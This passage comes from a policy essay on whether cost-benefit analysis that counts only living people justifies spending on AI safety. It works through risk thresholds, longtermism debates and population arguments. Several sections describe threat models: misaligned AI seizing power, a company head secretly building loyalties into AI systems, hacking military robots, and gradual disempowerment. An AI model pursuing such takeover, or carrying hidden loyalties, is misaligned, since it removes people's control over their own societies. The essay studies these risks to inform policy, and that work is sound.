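| Expert panel, by 2050 | 0.8% | 1% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress, by 2050 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Sceptics in the 22-person study | 0.016% | 6% |

The estimates of risk differ by a factor of more than 600, but the research passes in every row if it removes about a seventeenth of the risk. All these figures still use the low value of a statistical life and the 7% discount rate. The reply therefore works well for a modest research budget. A critic has to argue either that the risk is far below even the sceptics' estimate or that the research would achieve almost nothing. The second objection is more serious, because the threshold applies to the reduction in risk rather than to the risk itself.

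A threshold this low might seem to justify spending on any imaginable danger. Tarsney discusses this problem for longtermism, where the case for action can rest on "Pascalian" probabilities, or tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They are named after Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

Counting only people now alive limits the problem, because the loss is large but finite. At the lowest official value per life, all American lives together are worth $2.3 quadrillion, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth at most $2.3 million. Tarsney mentions that Earth could stay habitable for some 500 million years. If 8 billion people lived in each century of that period and all counted equally, the same reduction would be worth about 5 million times as much, or over $11 trillion.

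The limit only partly solves the problem, because a hundred speculative dangers could each qualify for a $10 billion programme, at a total cost of $1 trillion. An official could reasonably ask for independent reason to believe that a danger is real and that the proposed work would reduce it. There is better reason to believe this of the danger from AI than of most speculative dangers, since many people who build AI assign it a substantial risk, but it is harder to show that the proposed work would reduce that risk.

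For expensive policies, the thresholds fall inside the range of expert disagreement. On Jones's assumptions, with all ten years of cost counted, safety spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.3%. The expert panel's estimate of 0.8% per decade is well below that, and Hubinger's 10% is well above it. If Bostrom is right about what people would lose by waiting, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.67 percentage points. That is a fifteenth of Hubinger's 10%, but at least a third of the extinction risk implied by the panel's 2% estimate for catastrophe by 2050, since some of those catastrophes might not kill everyone.

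## What a test confined to living people leaves out

The calculations so far have mostly counted deaths among people now alive. A cost-benefit test that counts only those deaths gives too little weight to an AI catastrophe that could leave most people alive but permanently powerless, and to precautions that would mainly help people not yet born. An analyst can sometimes correct this by counting more of what living people care about. In other cases, the harm or the precaution matters greatly only to someone who cares about future generations and doesn't discount them heavily.

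### Losing control without dying

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. People might live on in a dystopia or become marginal to their own civilization, and either condition could last indefinitely.

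Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might protect many people. The post puts the chance of such a preference at about 85%. A reader replied that it was at most 10% to 15%, which shows how little evidence there is.

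If the post is roughly right, deaths alone still justify almost as much safety spending. If half of humanity would die, instead of the 56% that Shulman and Thornley assume, their $10 billion of AI research would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 58,000 to be justified, rather than 1 in 65,000.

The value of a statistical life covers only death, so it still leaves out the survivors' loss of freedom. But cost-benefit analysis can include anything people would pay to avoid. Shulman and Thornley point out that the US Department of Justice has counted what Americans would pay to prevent rape in prisons. Economists could similarly ask what people would pay to avoid living under the permanent rule of machines, though few people have thought about it enough to give a considered answer.

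Suppose a takeover killed nobody but made the rest of everyone's life worth a fifth less. If an analyst treats that as a fifth of a death for each person, the research breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 1 in 23,000. If the loss is only a twentieth, it must lower the risk by about 1 in 5,800. These new calculations use Shulman and Thornley's low value per life and 7% discount rate and exclude future generations, so an analyst can count this harm without accepting longtermism or a low discount rate.

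### Entrenched tyranny

People might also use AI to take power from other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into one generation of systems and have those systems pass it on to the next. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to design weapons or hack into an army's robots.

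Strikes and mass disobedience would threaten such a regime less, because the ruler could do without the people taking part. Forethought adds that the leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might gain control over the rest of the world, and could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power would do harm and why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Forethought has a plausible explanation for why they would fail, since many of them depend on people refusing orders, but it applies only to AI that can replace soldiers and officials almost completely.

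An analyst who counts only deaths could overrate research that prevents a takeover by machines, because the same research might make a coup easier. The more reliably AI systems obey their operators, the more useful they are to a would-be dictator. Many of Forethought's proposed remedies are cheap, such as checking models for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. Living citizens' interest in staying free is probably enough to justify them.

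A permanent tyranny would also harm everyone born under it. The share of the total harm that falls on people now alive depends on δ. The next table is a new calculation for the same simple population as before, in which everyone dies at 80. It assumes that the regime lasts forever and lowers each person's wellbeing by the same amount every year.

| δ | Share borne by people now alive, if the loss begins now | If it begins in 40 years |
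|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.4% | 40% | 12% |
| 3% | 62% | 21% |
| 7% | 82% | 33% |

If an analyst ignores later generations, they still count most of the harm from a permanent tyranny that begins soon at Nordhaus's initial δ of 3%, but miss 96% of it at Stern's 0.1%. Estimates of how bad a permanent tyranny would be therefore still depend on the disputed choice of δ, even if the tyranny begins tomorrow.

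Under a tyranny, future people would exist and live badly, and ordinary climate policy already gives weight to harms of that kind. A full valuation of these harms therefore requires only a low δ and concern for whoever is born later, not longtermism's more contested claim that it is a great loss if future people never exist.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a coup or a rebellion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive route, in which competition and trust lead people to hand decisions to AI until those decisions become too complex to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists slow growth in AI's economic, cultural and political influence as one way people might lose control.

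*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour equal about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to voters. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, since companies that had replaced their workers could use their growing wealth to influence politics.

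Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, which could end in extinction. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, but lose influence over society's direction.

Relative disempowerment is the hardest case for a test confined to living people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems dominating people, leaving them unable to get what they need, and merely playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The first two plainly hurt the people who experience them. In the third case, which is relative disempowerment, someone alive today might prosper while AI took over decisions about humanity's future, and the whole process could count as a gain in a cost-benefit analysis.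 To call it a catastrophe, an analyst has to value humanity's long-term potential or find that living people would pay to preserve it.

Absolute disempowerment would badly hurt anyone alive when it happened, but it might take decades. If an analyst uses a 3% discount rate and counts only people alive today, a loss 40 years from now keeps about 8% of its value. To give that loss much weight, the analyst would have to include later generations, use a lower rate, or both.

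The evidence for this process is thin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed many conversations with AI assistants and found people treating the assistant as an authority or apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, for reasons the study could not establish. These findings concern individuals' judgment and are far from showing that institutions are escaping human control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert gave the loss of human agency a 10% chance of being catastrophic under current policies and a 5% chance with pragmatic precautions.

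*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A society whose institutions were breaking down might not be able to sustain that progress. The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which the economy thrives throughout.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the harm, so valuing it correctly would not be enough to justify a programme. A government that gave enormous weight to future generations would have the same problem.

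### Refuges and other costly protection

Shulman and Thornley use "pure longtermist goods" to mean measures that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilization.

Refuges fail a cost-benefit test that counts only living people, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the United States spent $16.5 billion over a decade on refuges for 10,000 people who would otherwise die, and that the chance of needing them was 1%. At $7 million a life, the expected benefit would be 10,000 × 1% × $7 million, or $700 million, about 4% of the cost. This calculation leaves out the main benefit, which is that the human species might continue. A refuge on an island that could close its borders would pass the test if it protected everyone already living there.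 Refuges of any kind make more sense against a pandemic than against a hostile AI, which might be able to find and reach the survivors.

A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations could also justify spending huge sums to reduce small risks. It might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on any technology that was even slightly dangerous, or pay other countries to let it monitor their water for new diseases. Living people would bear the cost through taxes and reduced public services, and they might also miss out on new medicines. Shulman and Thornley call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place.

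They would let voters decide how much to spend on such things. Cost-benefit analysis can include altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. An American appeals court set some precedent for this when it rejected a method of assessing environmental damage because the method ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which is the source of the $16.5 billion above.

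Surveys suggest that this concern exists and can grow. Shulman and Thornley cite one in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to imagine a much better future. These answers do not show that anyone would pay $5. The method also brings longtermist values back into the calculation, but as the preferences of some voters, which an official can count without sharing.

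### Benefits to other countries

A test can also leave out living people in other countries. On Shulman and Thornley's low figures, for example, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so their $1 trillion measure would fail a test that counts only benefits to Americans.

The same measure would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At a 7% discount rate over ten years, it would be worth its cost if lives worldwide were valued at an average of at least $393,000 each. If the United States paid the full $646 billion it stood to gain, other countries would need to value their citizens' lives at only about $145,000 each to justify paying the rest. Both figures are new calculations based on Shulman and Thornley's assumptions.

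Smaller countries face the problem much sooner. In comments on an earlier draft of Shulman and Thornley's chapter, Ord noted that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and a value per life of about £2 million. He thought the $400 billion programme would fail a British test by a factor of around 25. That seems too harsh, though the programme would still clearly fail. Britain's 2026 Budget lowered the discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, and at the new rate the benefit to Britain would be about £55 billion, a little under a fifth of the cost at $1.30 to the pound. The $10 billion of AI research might pass even if Britain paid for all of it, since it would only have to lower the risk by about 1 in 7,000.

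Counting foreigners' lives requires concern for people in other places, but not for people in other times. Governments could do without even that concern if they shared the cost, with each paying no more than its own citizens gain. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, and Ord notes that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would benefit. Thornley takes some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American analysts found that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, and more so if other countries joined. Agreement would be harder to reach on an expensive AI measure that no country could justify alone.

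### Would a longtermist policy achieve much more?

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk "by almost as much" as a strong longtermist one. Their main reasons are that the best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new diseases, also save living people cheaply, and that each further measure achieves less because earlier ones have already removed part of the danger.

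They illustrate the second reason with engineered diseases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped disease destroys humanity's prospects, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point.

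The example supports their claim less than it appears to. If only the first measure passed a cost-benefit test, a policy based on that test would achieve two-thirds of the total risk reduction rather than almost all of it. By their own best estimate, the $400 billion programme would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade from 1.85% to 1.35%, so most of the risk would remain. Their claim therefore holds only if no expensive measure could remove much of the rest. A long delay in building advanced AI might be such a measure, because people who care only about their own lives would end the delay while the risk was still falling.

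The two policies would also divide money differently. Ord estimates that a full-scale nuclear war this century is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An official trying to save living people would therefore spend more on preventing nuclear war, while a longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of that money to AI and pandemics.

#### Ord's objection

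Ord agreed that concern for living people justifies substantial spending, but he rejected the claim that the longtermist case leads to extreme sacrifice. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up trillions of possible lives. For example, someone might see humanity as a partnership across 10,000 generations and feel that their generation has a duty not to end it.

He also argued that giving future people equal weight doesn't entitle a government to demand unlimited sacrifices for them. Most people think foreigners matter as much as their compatriots, yet few conclude that a state may impoverish its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can accept the same limits. Ord's own budget proposal was modest. He estimated that the world spent less than 0.001% of its output on existential risks, and suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, possibly rising to 1%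 later.

Thornley answered that the chapter's target was the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the huge number of happy lives the future might contain. He accepted that other arguments avoid extreme conclusions, but objected that an official cannot use them to work out how much a measure must lower the risk for each billion dollars it costs. He clarified that campaigners may appeal to future generations, as long as the policies they ask for pass a test based on costs, benefits and voters' altruism.

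Thornley is right that a duty to earlier generations does not by itself determine how much to spend. But the cost-benefit test depends on a guess about how far spending would lower the risk, so it is somewhat less precise than it looks. The practical disagreement is also small, because Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost a little under 0.2% of American GDP a year, between Ord's first target of 0.1% and his later one of 1%.

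### How much future is at stake?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists have greatly exaggerated how much value a test confined to living people leaves out. He accepts for the sake of argument that additional happy lives make the world better, and disputes only the calculations.

Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, or about 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad replies that this reduction has to apply to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, which nobody alive today can arrange.

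Thorstad's next objection concerns the dangers that remain after a government has dealt with one of them. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more full centuries on average. Removing all the risk in this century and none in later ones would raise that average to five. The gain is one century whatever the constant level of risk, so a prediction that the world will always be dangerous weakens the longtermist case.

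The effect on real estimates is large. In one well-known model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme could save a year of life for between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk in each century and a programme that affects only the present century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

Longtermists can escape this objection if humanity is passing through a brief period of danger and will be much safer afterwards. AI fits that pattern better than most threats, since people might have to survive its arrival only once. But dangerous systems could still follow safe early ones. Thorstad also thinks longtermists rely more heavily than they have justified on the hypothesis that the danger will be brief.

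His final objection is about population. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and in many countries they are already too low to keep the population constant. If the world average settles at 1.66 children per woman, one projection is that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With lifespans of 80 years, they would have five to seven times as many years ahead of them in total as people now alive. Counting them equally, without discounting, would multiply the benefit of preventing extinction by six to eight. That is a large difference, but estimates of AI risk vary far more.

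No one can predict birth rates centuries ahead, and AI could upset the projection by extending lives or creating digital minds. A longtermist can also reply that even a 1% chance of 10^16 future lives is worth 10^14 lives in expectation, but this brings back the problem of small chances of enormous payoffs. Thorstad's models cover only extinction, so they do not show how much is at stake in a lasting tyranny. At most, they establish that the omitted value could range from several times the value of present lives to vastly more.

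### A sound argument or only a persuasive one?

Some people who justify AI safety spending by its benefits to people alive today care mainly about future generations, and choose this argument because governments will listen to it. Their motives do not make the argument unsound. If a safety programme's benefits to living people justify its cost, that is a good reason to fund it, even for someone who has stronger reasons.

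The motives do give others reason to check the numbers, because a person who would support the spending anyway may be tempted to choose a high estimate of the risk or an optimistic guess about what research can achieve. Shulman and Thornley warn advocates against the related mistake of counting future lives in a measure's benefits and then comparing the result with a spending limit designed for present lives. They also ask longtermists to accept the cost-benefit standard in private lobbying as well as in public, so that other voters can trust them not to demand more later.

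That commitment is hard to keep because the standard sometimes leads to conclusions longtermists dislike. Most refuges fail it unless voters want them, a catastrophe in 2070 counts for little, and a long delay that would make AI much safer may fail too. Advocates who treat present lives as a real standard have to accept these conclusions. If they appeal to future generations whenever a conclusion is unwelcome, they may still be right about the policy, but they have to defend the premises about δ and future people that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.
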